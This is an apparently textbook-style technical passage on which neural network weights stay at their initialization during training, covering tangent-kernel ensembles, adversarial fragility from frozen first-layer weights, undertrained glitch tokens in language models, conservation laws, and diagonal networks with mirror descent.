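Bobby He and colleagues similarly add a fixed random function to each network in the ensemble. This function's covariance is the earlier layers' contribution to the tangent kernel, which is missing from the covariance of f₀. After training, the ensemble's spread matches that of the Bayesian posterior whose prior covariance is the tangent kernel, whereas a standard ensemble's spread does not. In the infinite-width limit, this spread is never smaller than that of a standard ensemble. In the example, adding the function raises the standard deviation at distance 1 from 0.57 to 0.88.

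He and colleagues trained ensembles on MNIST digits and tested them on digits mixed with images of letters, counting every prediction on a letter as an error. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.6, the modified ensembles had more than 15 percent lower error than standard ones, but they also made about 0.2 percent more errors on ordinary digits. With CIFAR-10 photographs and images of house numbers, there was no clear difference between the modified and standard ensembles in error at a given confidence. Their theory assumes lazy training, so it doesn't account for networks learning different features from different seeds.

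### When agreement is misleading

The difference between two lazy networks doesn't depend on the targets, because the targets affect only the prediction from a zero initial function, which is the same for both. Replacing all the training targets with random numbers would leave the spread of the ensemble unchanged, so the spread can't show whether every network is extrapolating with the wrong kind of function.

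Suppose an ensemble of bias-free ReLU networks with different initializations trains on a single example, with input 1 and target 1. Every trained network predicts exactly 100 at the input 100, because its output is proportional to the input for positive inputs. If the true rule is to square the input, the correct answer is 10,000, and all the networks make the same error. Their predictions do differ at the input −1, where each network still computes its own initial function.

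Rocha and colleagues report confident errors of this kind on a target that oscillates with distance from a center. A model that recovers the exact rule can determine the answers to 56.3 percent of the distant test inputs from the training data. Ensembles of neural networks were confident but wrong on those inputs, while uncertainty measures based on distance from the data assigned the same inputs the highest uncertainty.

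The size of the spread also depends on choices made before training. Doubling a prior function doubles its contribution to the disagreement, though the data are no less informative. He et al. had to tune the scale of the targets relative to the kernel, and found that changing it could improve accuracy on familiar inputs while worsening performance on unfamiliar ones, or the reverse. With antisymmetric initialization, f₀ is zero for every seed, so infinitely wide lazy networks would agree at every input, however far from the data.

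## Weights that stay at initialization in networks that learn features

A lazy network keeps part of its initial function because its tangent features hardly change. When a network learns features, the weight directions that the data leave undetermined change during training, as they did in the product model abx, and most of the linear argument fails. Part of the argument still holds exactly for the first layer, because its inputs are the data, which training does not change.

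### Every first-layer update is a sum of training inputs

Suppose a fully connected network multiplies its input x by a matrix, and let w be the row of this matrix that holds the incoming weights of one hidden unit. Whatever the later layers do, the loss depends on w only through the numbers w·x₁, …, w·x_n. A gradient step therefore changes w by

−η(δ₁x₁ + … + δ_nx_n)

where δ_i is the slope of the loss with respect to w·x_i. In a linear model with squared loss, δ_i is just the error on example i. Here it depends on all the weights in the network and can change in complicated ways, but it is still only a coefficient. Each update is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the part of w orthogonal to all of them never moves. This is true for any width, depth and initialization scale, however much the features change.

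One example is a network with a single ReLU unit, f(x) = a·max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are now the two coordinates of the input. Training starts at a = 1 and w = (1, 0.5), with the single training input (1, 0) and target 4. The weights a and w₁ always receive equal updates, so both grow from 1 to 2. The tangent features at the training input double, so the network learns features, but w₂ stays at 0.5 because its gradient contains the factor x₂ = 0.

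Adding biases makes little difference, because a direction orthogonal to all the training inputs stays orthogonal when we extend each input by the constant 1 that the bias multiplies. Other training choices affect the orthogonal part of the weights as they affect the null component of a linear model, so Adam usually shifts it. But if the unused direction is a single input coordinate, such as a corner pixel that is blank in every training image, the gradient for that coordinate's weights is exactly zero at every step, so even Adam doesn't move them.

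The argument is much weaker for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of first-layer weights to every patch of an image. The relevant inputs are then all the patches in the training set. A patch of 3 by 3 color pixels has only 27 numbers, and a modest collection of photographs contains enough different patches to span all 27 dimensions, so training can change the first-layer weights in every direction.

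### Later layers have no such fixed subspace

An update to the second layer is also a weighted sum of that layer's inputs. These are the activations of the first hidden layer, and they change whenever the first-layer weights do.

With 100 training examples and 1,000 hidden units, the activations span at most 100 dimensions, so a single step leaves each row of the second-layer weights unchanged along at least 900 directions. The next step uses slightly different activations, so it can change the weights along some of those 900. Ten steps could in principle be enough to change them along all 1,000. The changes outside the original span are small in the lazy regime, where the activations barely move, but they need not be small in a network that learns features.

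If a first-layer ReLU unit outputs zero on every training input at initialization, its incoming weights get no gradient, so it keeps outputting zero on those inputs. Its outgoing weights therefore get no gradient either, and both sets of weights stay exactly at their initial values. The unit can still be active on a new input, and its initial weights then affect the network's output.

### How frozen weights make a classifier fragile

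In 2023, researchers used the first-layer result to explain part of a well-known weakness of neural networks, that a tiny change to an input can flip the predicted class. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study the network

N(x) = u₁max(0, w₁·x) + … + u_m max(0, w_m·x)

where w₁, …, w_m are now the weight vectors of its m hidden units. The inputs have d dimensions, but all the training data lie in a linear subspace with only d − ℓ dimensions, so ℓ counts the directions that the data never use. The entries of each w_i start as independent normal random numbers with variance 1/d. Each output weight u_i is 1/√m or −1/√m at random and stays fixed. Gradient descent, with or without mini-batches, trains the first layer on the logistic loss.

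Let x₀ be any point in the data subspace, and let k be the number of hidden units that are active there after training. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the part of the gradient of N at x₀ that points out of the subspace has length at least

√(kℓ/2md)

This is the gradient with respect to the input, so it measures how fast the output changes as x₀ moves off the subspace. The bound depends on k/m, the share of hidden units that are active, and ℓ/d, the share of input directions that the data leave unused. With 784 input dimensions, data in a 28-dimensional subspace and half the hidden units active, the bound is about 0.49.

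The gradient of N at x₀ is the sum of u_iw_i over the active units. Its part outside the subspace comes only from the frozen parts of the weights, which keep their random initial values. These frozen parts affect neither the training nor which units are active at x₀, because x₀ and the training inputs all lie in the subspace. The part of the gradient outside the subspace is therefore a sum of k independent random vectors with ℓ entries each, where each entry has variance 1/(md). Its expected squared length is kℓ/(md), and its actual squared length is very unlikely to be less than half of that.

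Whether a gradient of this size is dangerous depends on the sizes of the outputs and inputs. If each input coordinate is around 1, the inputs have length around √d. The outputs on the least confidently classified training points stay much smaller than √d, because the logistic loss becomes almost flat once they reach about (log d)². A step much shorter than the input could then change the sign of the output.

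A large gradient at one point doesn't guarantee this, since the slope could flatten out a short distance away. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that a perturbation orthogonal to the data flips the predicted class, with a length of at most

8√2 |N(x₀)| (m/k′) √(d/ℓ)

where k′ counts the active units whose output weights oppose the current prediction. For a given predicted class, its direction is the same at every x₀, and only its length varies. The theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which is a severe condition at ordinary sizes. With 784 input dimensions, it allows at most three hidden units. Melamed and colleagues regard the condition as a limitation of their proof technique, and their experiments use far wider networks.

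### Smaller initial weights move the boundary away

If the frozen weights cause the fragility, shrinking them should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues show that when the initial weights have standard deviation β, the gradient off the subspace is at most

β√(2kℓ/m)

with the same high probability. At the standard β = 1/√d, this is exactly twice the lower bound, so the two results together determine the gradient to within a factor of 2. Dividing the initial weights by 10 divides both bounds by 10 if the same number of units is active. With β = 1/(d√2), the gradient is at most 1/√d, and changing the output by 1 at that slope would take a perturbation of length √d, about as long as the input itself. L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared length of the weights, multiplies the frozen parts by 1 − ηλ at each step, as weight decay does in a linear model, and the upper bound shrinks by the same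 factor.

The experiments test these predictions in settings that the proofs do not cover, including small examples in which all layers are trained. In one experiment, a network with 100 hidden units learns to classify seven points on a diagonal line in the plane. With default initial weights, the boundary between the classes passes close to the points, so a short step perpendicular to the line crosses it. Dividing the initial weights by 3 or adding L2 regularization moves the boundary much farther away in that direction. The same happens in a network with five layers.

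Another dataset is a grid of 25 points in three dimensions, on the plane where the third coordinate equals 0.5. This plane doesn't pass through the origin, so the weights on the third coordinate change during training. With a trained bias, gradient descent preserves the difference between the weight on the third coordinate and half the bias. The boundary still moved away from the points when the initial weights were smaller.

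In the most informative test, Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on two datasets in 784 dimensions: random points on a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace, and MNIST digits projected onto their 32 main directions of variation. They divided the initial first-layer weights by larger and larger factors and, after training, searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the predicted class of each of 200 points. Smaller initial weights made the networks harder to fool with perturbations orthogonal to the data subspace and with unrestricted perturbations, but barely changed their robustness to perturbations inside it. A general gain in robustness would have appeared in all three searches, so this is good evidence that the frozen weights are responsible.

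### Real data rarely lie exactly in a subspace

The digits lie exactly in a subspace because they were projected onto it. In the original images, 86 directions account for 90 percent of the variance and 153 for 95 percent. For CIFAR-10, it takes 98 and 216 directions. The remaining directions have small but nonzero variance, so gradient descent trains the weights along them. If training is short, these weights may stay close to their initial values, as they do along the slow directions of a linear model, but the exact result no longer applies.

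The result also depends on the data lying in a flat subspace. Points on a circle vary along only one dimension but span a plane, so no first-layer direction in that plane is frozen. Images are often thought to lie near a low-dimensional curved surface, which can likewise span most or all of the input space. Melamed and colleagues leave open when small perturbations perpendicular to a curved surface can flip a trained network's prediction.

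### Words that a language model has never seen

Language models are a large-scale example in which some input directions are exactly unused. A language model splits text into tokens, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up each token's row of numbers in an embedding table. This lookup is the same as multiplying the table by a vector that is 1 at the token's position and 0 elsewhere. The table is therefore a first layer, and a token that never occurs in the training text is an input coordinate that is always zero.

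If a token never occurs in the training data, its row of the input embedding table gets no gradient. Without weight decay, the row keeps its initial random values, even under Adam. Weight decay shrinks it toward zero without changing its direction. The exception is a model with tied embeddings, which also uses this table to compute the probability of each possible next token. Every training step lowers the scores of the tokens that didn't come next, including those that never occur, and this changes their rows.

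Such tokens exist because developers usually build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. Users call them "glitch tokens" because they can make a model produce garbled or unrelated text. The best-known example is "_SolidGoldMagikarp" (the underscore stands for a space).

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find undertrained tokens from a model's weights. For models with separate input and output tables, they rank tokens by the length of their input rows, since the rows of tokens rarely seen in training tend to be short. For models with tied tables, they use the direction of the rows. Tokens that never occur all receive similar updates, so their rows end up pointing in similar directions. Land and Bartolo average the rows of a few tokens known to be unused and look for other rows that point the same way. They then test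 the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens with prompts that ask the model to repeat the token, and count a token as undertrained if the model never gives it a probability of 1 percent or more.

| Model | Vocabulary size | Tied tables | Confirmed tokens, out of those tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | Yes | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | No | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | No | 10 of 993 |
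| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | No | 178 of 993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | No | 556 of 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | No | 2,450 of 2,966 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | Yes | 3,161 of 5,117 |

Confirmed tokens typically make up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. Mismatch between the vocabulary and the training text explains much of the variation between models. GPT-NeoX was trained on the same text used to build its vocabulary, and it has 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo uses the same vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it has 178.

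The model may have seen a confirmed token during training, because very rare tokens can also fail the test. OLMo v1.7's training text is public, so Land and Bartolo compared its weights with actual token counts. All their measures followed the counts closely, from tokens that never occur to the most common ones. When they ran the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible tokens, it confirmed 191, and 175 of those were in the top 2 percent.

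Differences in weight decay between models also match the theory. OLMo v1.7 applies weight decay to its embedding table, and the rows for unseen tokens are close to zero. These rows are not near zero in the first version of OLMo, which used no weight decay. GPT-NeoX and the related Pythia models apply weight decay only to weights that the current batch uses, so the rows for unseen tokens do not decay and stay small but clearly nonzero.

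A later study of 182,517 tokens in seven models, described in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), introduced GlitchHunter, which looks for dense clusters of unusual embeddings. GlitchMiner, a tool that followed, searches for tokens that make the model most uncertain about what comes next. In *MUTANT*, Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025) gave two models with tied tables and 1 billion weights dummy tokens that never occur, and looked for other tokens with similar rows. The models' vocabularies shared their first 90 percent, and the model whose last 10 percent was common multi-word phrases had far fewer of these suspicious tokens than the model whose last 10 percent was more pieces of words.

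### A precise test of the frozen rows

*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks the predicted shrinkage in 291 public model repositories. It looks for tokens that ordinary text can produce but whose input rows are shorter than 10⁻⁶, and finds them in 67 of the 190 models with separate input and output tables and in none of the 101 with tied tables.

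The rows of one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, could be compared with its training text and learning-rate schedule. It has 251 nearly zero rows, and none of their tokens appears in a sample of 364 million training tokens. Every token in the sample has a row with a length between 0.11 and 0.60. If weight decay alone acted on the unseen rows, the schedule would multiply their lengths by a factor between e^(−26) and e^(−27). The measured factor is about e^(−26.3), and 250 of the 251 rows have lengths between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹². Random rows with 2,048 entries, as in this model, would differ in length by about this much at initialization. Training on more than 5 trillion tokens therefore seems to have done nothing to these rows except shrink them.

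The shrunken rows can disrupt a later training run that does use their tokens. Liu and colleagues studied gated models, which summarize earlier text in a running state and multiply that state by a factor computed from the current token. If the token's row is nearly zero, so is the factor, and the activations stay tiny through many layers. Normalization layers then enlarge the gradient by up to 1,000 times per layer. The gradient still fits in the 32-bit number format, but the usual gradient clipping squares it to compute its length, and the square can be too large for the format. The length then counts as infinite, and dividing by it sets every gradient in the model to zero. When Liu and colleagues continued training a model with 4 billion weights on Telugu text, just 62 rows zeroed the current batch's gradients on about 20 percent of steps. Clipping the embedding gradients separately prevented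 this. Most transformers avoid the problem because attention in the first layer mixes in information from earlier tokens.

Exempting the embedding table from weight decay keeps unseen rows at their initial length but lets the rest of the table grow. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, report that the typical size of an entry in OLMo 2's table, which is exempt, grew from 0.020 initially to 0.153 after 300,000 steps. An untouched row would by then be less than one-seventh as long as a typical one. The growth also makes a new vocabulary slower to learn, because a fixed learning rate becomes small relative to the table. In their own small networks, however, applying weight decay to the table raised the training loss slightly.

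A weight whose gradient is zero can still change if the optimizer applies weight decay. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes a run that added Indian-language tokens to an existing model and was meant to train only the new rows. The code set the gradients of the old rows to zero, but AdamW still applied weight decay, and the old rows drifted by about 4 percent over 8,000 steps. English scores fell almost to chance while the training loss looked normal. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell from 79 percent in the original model to 34 percent after this run. Restoring the old rows after every step stopped the drift. The drift may not explain the whole collapse, because a run on Indian-language text alone reached only 50 percent,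 and the score returned to 79 percent in the final run, which included some English text.

### Directions that barely move although the data use them

The weights in frozen rows and on unused pixels get no gradient from the data. Recent work has found that weights can also stay near their initial values in directions that the data do use.

In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) analyze a two-layer network with d inputs and K outputs, where K is much smaller than d. The activation is smooth, unlike a ReLU, and only the first layer trains, on the squared loss. They whiten the inputs, transforming them to vary equally in every direction. Whitened inputs span the whole input space, so no first-layer direction is exactly frozen. They prove that, under some assumptions about how the gradient shrinks, the first-layer weights still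 change very little along d − 2K of the d input directions.

The reason is that the network has few outputs. If the initial weights are small, every hidden unit operates in the nearly linear part of its activation function, and the first gradient is approximately a matrix of rank K, so it changes the weights along only K input directions and K combinations of hidden units. The initial weights link those combinations to up to K further input directions, for a total of up to 2K. The gradient turns away from its initial directions only later in training, when it has become small. The slow subspace therefore depends on the initial weights and the first gradient, and a single pass through the data is enough to compute it.

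In experiments under these conditions, the predicted subspace accounted for almost all of the change in the weights. The same was true of the first three layers of four-layer networks, even though later layers have no exactly frozen directions. Xu and colleagues found the slow directions of a later layer by passing those of the first layer through the initial weights. The pattern was weaker with Adam and with Muon, another optimizer, and first-layer weights in ReLU networks moved noticeably more in the directions predicted to be slow. Weights therefore tend to change mostly within the predicted subspace in certain networks, but this is not an invariance like that of the first layer.

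The small subspace is still enough for some tasks. Xu and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in 10 classes, and restricted each hidden layer to 20 dimensions, which reduced the number of weights from 1.85 million to 40,400. When this network started in the predicted subspace, its test loss and accuracy nearly matched the full network's throughout training, but it got stuck at a clearly worse solution when it started in a random subspace of the same size.

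Training in a random subspace works in some other problems. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) studies small networks that solve differential equations. Networks with 480 weights reached the same final loss when training could move them only within a random 10-dimensional subspace, although it took longer. This shows that a good solution exists close to the subspace, but not that unrestricted training would stay there, so it gives little evidence about which initial weights ordinary training preserves.

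### A frozen weight does not freeze the function

In a linear model, a frozen null component adds a fixed term, w₀·x_out, to the output. The effect of a frozen first-layer weight is not fixed in this way, because its contribution passes through the rest of the network.

In the one-unit example, w₂ stays at 0.5, but the output at the orthogonal input (0, 1) rises from 0.5 to 1 because the output weight a doubles. If we instead fix a at 1, as Melamed and colleagues fix their output weights, w₁ has to grow from 1 to 4 to fit the target, and the output at (0, 1) stays at 0.5. Training likewise leaves their network's output unchanged at every input orthogonal to all the training data.

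It isn't true for inputs that lie only partly outside the span of the data. At (−0.25, 1), the unit's input before training is −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25, so the output is 0.25. After training, the unit's input is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the ReLU outputs zero. The frozen weight is unchanged but no longer affects the output at this point. In a linear model with the same weights, it would contribute 0.5 to the output both before and after training.

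The same applies to a token that never occurs in the training data. Without weight decay, its embedding row keeps its initial random values, but training changes every layer above it, so the model's response to the token can still change greatly.

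## Small solvable networks: how initialization scale changes the undetermined part

Even with a hidden unit's frozen weights, the network's output can still change on inputs outside the data span. We can calculate the size of this change and what determines it in two networks small enough to solve by hand. We train both on the example from the linear sections, input x = (3, 4) with target 10, and track the output at the orthogonal input (4, −3). A linear model's output there stays at 4 if its weights start at (1, 0), and at 0 if they start at zero.

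Training here means gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, on half the squared error.

### One hidden unit

The single-unit network computes f(x) = a(w·x), with incoming weights w and an outgoing weight a. It starts at a = 1 and w = (1, 0), so its initial function is the same as that of the linear model. If r is the current residual, 10 − f(x), the weights follow

da/dt = r(w·x) and dw/dt = r a x

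Every change to w is a multiple of (3, 4), so the null component of w stays at (0.64, −0.48). The inner product of w with (4, −3) therefore stays at 4, and the output at the input (4, −3) is always 4a.

To find the final value of a, multiply the first equation by a and take the inner product of the second with w. Both right-hand sides become r a(w·x), so a² and ‖w‖² grow at the same rate and their difference keeps its initial value, which is 0. Let s be the length of the part of w along (3, 4). The null component has length 0.8, so

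a² = s² + 0.64

The network fits the data when 5as = 10. Solving the two equations gives s ≈ 1.306 and a ≈ 1.531. The output at (4, −3) rises from 4 to about 6.13, although the null component of w does not change.

Most of this rise would occur even in the linearized network. The tangent kernel of this model is a²(x·z) + (w·x)(w·z). The first term is zero for orthogonal inputs, but the second starts at 3 × 4 = 12, because training a affects every input z for which w·z is nonzero. The kernel of the training input with itself starts at 34, so the fixed-kernel formula gives 4 + 7 × 12/34 = 6.47. In the actual run, the kernel of the training input with itself grows from 34 to 101, and this change in the features lowers the result to 6.13.

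### The same initial function can lead to different trained functions

If we multiply a by 10 and divide w by 10, the network still computes the same function. In a linear model with fixed features, that would guarantee the same result after training. Here the result depends on how the initial function is split between the layers:

| Initial a | Initial w | a² − ‖w‖² | Kernel at (3, 4), before and after | Linearized prediction at (4, −3) | Trained output at (4, −3) |
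|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.1, 0) | 99.99 | 2,500 and 2,502 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 34 and 101 | 6.47 | 6.13 |
| 0.1 | (10, 0) | −99.99 | 900 and 905 | 13.33 | 13.31 |

When a is large, almost all of the change during training is in w, and the network behaves like the linear model. When w is large, almost all of the change is in a, which can only rescale the initial function. Raising the output from 3 to 10 at the training input therefore raises it from 4 to about 13.3 at the orthogonal one. Both of these runs are lazy, but they have different kernels, and only the balanced run learns features.

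Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) solve this model in general in *Get rich quick*. They describe its solution as a compromise between the shortest vector that fits the data and one that keeps the direction of the initial function. The balance depends on a² − ‖w‖². If the layers have separate learning rates η_a and η_w, the conserved quantity is η_w a² − η_a‖w‖², so training w faster resembles starting with a larger a.

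ReLU networks respond to imbalance differently from linear ones. When a unit has small incoming weights and a large outgoing weight, a small change in the incoming weights can turn them to a new direction. In a linear network this hardly affects the kernel, but in a ReLU network it changes which inputs activate the unit, so the tangent features can change quickly. Kunin and colleagues trained wide ReLU networks on data generated by a narrow one and found the lowest test loss when the weights were small overall and the outgoing weights were larger than the incoming ones.

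When both layers start small, at a = 0.01 and w = (0.01, 0), training raises the output at (4, −3) from 0.0004 to only 0.057, so the trained function is close to the minimum-norm solution. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, prove that fully connected two-layer linear networks with any number of hidden units approach this solution as their initial weights go to zero, provided training reaches a perfect fit. The tangent features change a great deal during training, so feature learning doesn't always lead to a different solution from the one a linear model finds.

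Azulay and colleagues also conclude that large weights make training lazy if the ratio between the layers stays fixed. This holds only if the initial error stays moderate, as the criterion of Chizat and colleagues implies. For example, with initial weights a = 10 and w = (10, 0), the output at the training input starts at 300. The linearization predicts a final output of 298 at (4, −3), but the trained network outputs 320 there, and the kernel falls by half during training.

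### Conservation laws

The difference a² − ‖w‖² is a conservation law, which *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) defines as a function of the weights that keeps its initial value under gradient flow for every dataset and initialization. The null component of w does not qualify because the data determine which directions are null.

*An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) derives such laws from symmetries. Multiplying a by a constant and dividing w by the same constant doesn't change the output, so the loss is flat in the direction (a, −w). The gradient is therefore perpendicular to that direction, which means that a² and ‖w‖² change at the same rate. Not every symmetry yields a law, and *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) works out when one does.

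Larger networks have many such laws. In a ReLU network without biases, each hidden unit conserves the sum of its squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights. An attention layer, which combines information from different tokens in a transformer, conserves QQᵀ − KKᵀ, where Q and K are the matrices that produce its queries and keys. Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, show that the known laws for ReLU networks of any depth are the only ones the architecture implies.

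These laws make it possible to eliminate hidden weights from the equations. In the single-unit network, let β = aw be the vector that determines the output, and let δ = a² − ‖w‖². Then

a² = [δ + √(δ² + 4‖β‖²)]/2

so the motion of β depends only on β, the data and a constant set at initialization. Marcotte and colleagues prove a similar result for deep ReLU networks from almost any kind of start, in terms of products of weights along paths through the network. For two-layer linear networks, they find that it can require a special relation between the layers' initial weights.

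Ordinary training satisfies the laws only approximately. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent on the single-unit network ends at an output of 6.05 instead of 6.13, because each finite step changes a² − ‖w‖² slightly. The null component of w still does not change at all. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies a² − ‖w‖² by e^(−2λt) over training time t. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) reports that momentum generally leaves fewer laws, and that those that remain involve time and the speed of the weights.

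A conserved quantity need not affect the trained function. Dangol (2026), in *Untrainable elements determine what physical learning remembers*, simulated circuits of adjustable resistors that learn from local voltage measurements. Two of the learning rules conserve the sum of the squared conductances, but multiplying every conductance by the same number doesn't change the circuit's outputs. When all the resistors could learn, changing the initial scale changed the learned function by only about 3 parts in 100 million. With four resistors held fixed, the median change was 8 percent, and with four fixed diodes it was 12 percent. A third rule, which does not conserve the sum, led to the same dependence on the initial scale, so the dependence came from the fixed parts rather than the conservation law.

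### A network with no initial function

In the single-unit network, the output at (4, −3) could be a distorted remnant of the initial function. A diagonal network rules out this explanation. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates of the input and each weight is a difference of squares:

w_i = u_i² − v_i²

All the u_i and v_i start at the same value α, so the initial function is zero everywhere. Each trainable weight affects only one input coordinate, so the result about frozen directions in fully connected first layers does not imply that any direction is frozen here.

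Training follows

du_i/dt = 2r x_i u_i and dv_i/dt = −2r x_i v_i

One weight grows at the same relative rate at which the other shrinks, so the product u_i v_i stays at α². If S is the residual added up over training time, the solution is u_i = αe^(2Sx_i) and v_i = αe^(−2Sx_i). Therefore

w_i = α²(e^(4Sx_i) − e^(−4Sx_i)) = 2α² sinh(4Sx_i)

Applying arcsinh, the inverse of sinh, gives

arcsinh(w_i/2α²) = 4Sx_i

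The right-hand sides form a vector that is a multiple of the training input. With several examples, each contributes a multiple of its own input, so the vector of transformed weights lies in the span of the training inputs, though the vector of weights w_i usually does not.

To fit the target, c = 4S must satisfy 6 sinh(3c) + 8 sinh(4c) = 10/α². Solving this numerically for different values of α gives:

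| α | Trained (w₁, w₂) | Sum of absolute values | Output at (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.20, 1.60) | 2.80 | −0.00002 |
| 1 | (1.17, 1.62) | 2.79 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | (0.55, 2.09) | 2.64 | −4.07 |
| 0.01 | (0.19, 2.36) | 2.55 | −6.31 |
| 0.001 | (0.06, 2.45) | 2.52 | −7.11 |
| Limit as α → 0 | (0, 2.5) | 2.50 | −7.50 |

When α is large, the weights need only a small relative change. Sinh is nearly linear in that range, so the solution is close to (1.2, 1.6), the result of linear training from zero. When α is small, the weights must grow by a large factor, and they grow exponentially. The coordinate with the larger input value grows faster and accounts for most of the fit. As α approaches zero, the network converges to the solution that uses only that coordinate, which is also the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

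The output approaches its limit slowly as α shrinks. For small α, it is about −7.5 + 12.4√α, so α must be below about 6 × 10⁻⁷ for the output to be within 0.01 of −7.5. If the two input values were closer together, the approach would be even slower, because neither coordinate would get far ahead of the other. Weight decay removes this dependence on the initialization. It shrinks u_i v_i as training continues, so even a network with a large α gradually moves toward the sparse solution.

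These outputs come entirely from the change in the features during training, not from the initial function or the initial kernel, and the initialization influences them only through α. At the start, the tangent kernel is 8α²(x·z), which is zero for the pair (3, 4) and (4, −3), so the linearized network would predict 0 at (4, −3) for every α. With α = 0.1, the kernel between the two inputs falls from 0 to about −74 during training, so raising the output at (3, 4) then lowers it at (4, −3).

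### The penalty that training minimizes

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, introduced this network to study the change from lazy training to feature learning. They prove that if gradient flow fits the data, it reaches the interpolating solution that minimizes

Q(w) = α²[q(w₁/α²) + q(w₂/α²) + …], where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

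The slope of Q with respect to w_i is arcsinh(w_i/2α²). At the minimum among interpolating solutions, Q can't fall along any null direction, so the vector of these slopes must lie in the data span. The calculation above shows that the weights satisfy this condition throughout training. Since Q is strictly convex, only one interpolating solution satisfies it.

When |w_i| is much smaller than α², its contribution to Q is close to w_i²/(4α²), so training favors a weight vector with a small Euclidean norm. When |w_i| is much larger than α², the contribution is close to |w_i| log(|w_i|/α²). The logarithm varies little between weights when α is tiny, so training favors a small sum of absolute values. Woodworth and colleagues prove that a moderately large α is enough to get close to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, but that α may have to be exponentially small to get close to the smallest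 sum of absolute values for every problem.

Q does not measure the distance that the trainable weights u and v move. With α = 0.1, the fit closest to the start in terms of u and v is at a squared distance of 2.18 and predicts about −6.8 at (4, −3). Gradient flow ends at a different fit, which is at a squared distance of 2.24 and predicts −4.07. The closest-fit property of linear models therefore does not carry over to the weights of a network that learns features.

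Whether a small α helps depends on the true rule. Woodworth and colleagues tested targets that depend on only a few of many inputs. For these targets, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs if α is small enough, but in proportion to the number of inputs if α is large. With close to the minimum number of examples, only an extremely small α worked, but slightly more data allowed a much larger α.

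Another experiment trained a product of two matrices to complete a 10-by-10 table of numbers from 60 of its entries. The true table had rank 1, meaning that every row was a multiple of the same row. No training example involves the 40 missing entries, so a linear model with one weight per entry would leave them at their initial values. The matrix product also left them there when α²k was well above 1, where α is the typical size of the initial weights and k is the width, the number of columns in each factor. When α²k was well below 1, training recovered the true table, including the missing entries. Width therefore matters as well as weight size, because a network with small weights can still preserve its initial function if it is wide enough.

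They also trained ReLU networks with 10,000 hidden units to fit a few points on a line. Large initial weights gave smooth curves resembling the cubic splines of lazy training, and small ones gave straight segments between the points. Changing the relative sizes of the layers' initial weights altered the smooth curves but not the straight segments.

### Mirror descent and the transformed null component

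The diagonal network is one case of a more general result. Suppose the vector w that determines the predictions is a function of other, trainable weights, and that gradient flow on those weights moves w according to

d∇ψ(w)/dt = −∇L(w)

for some strictly convex function ψ, where L is the loss. This is the continuous form of mirror descent, with ∇ψ(w) as the transformed coordinates. The right-hand side is a sum of training inputs, so the null component of ∇ψ(w) never changes. If ψ(w) is ½‖w‖², the transformed coordinates are the weights themselves and we recover the linear result. In the diagonal network, they are the values arcsinh(w_i/2α²). With w_i = u_i² alone, they are logarithms, as in the earlier example of mirror descent.

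The trained model is again the interpolating solution closest to its start, but "closest" now refers to the Bregman divergence,

ψ(w) − ψ(w₀) − ∇ψ(w₀)·(w − w₀)

which measures how far ψ rises above its tangent plane at w₀. For ½‖w‖² this is half the squared distance.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, give a condition under which such a ψ exists. A parametrization is "commuting" if, for any two coordinates of w, moving the trainable weights along the gradient of one and then the other leads to the same weights in either order. Under some technical assumptions, gradient flow on a commuting parametrization is mirror descent, with a ψ that depends on the parametrization and the starting weights but not on the loss. The diagonal network meets this condition because each coordinate has its own weights. Marcotte and colleagues note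 that practical networks rarely do.

Even the single-unit network does not meet this condition, because its predictions depend on β = aw and no function ψ satisfies the equation for β. But the hidden weights follow dw/dt = r a x, which differs from the required form only by the factor a. Azulay and colleagues observe that such a factor changes how fast the network moves along its path but not the path. After time is rescaled to remove the factor ("time warping"), the transformed coordinates of β are the hidden weights w, up to a constant. The transformed invariant is therefore the component of w orthogonal to the training inputs, which stays fixed during training.

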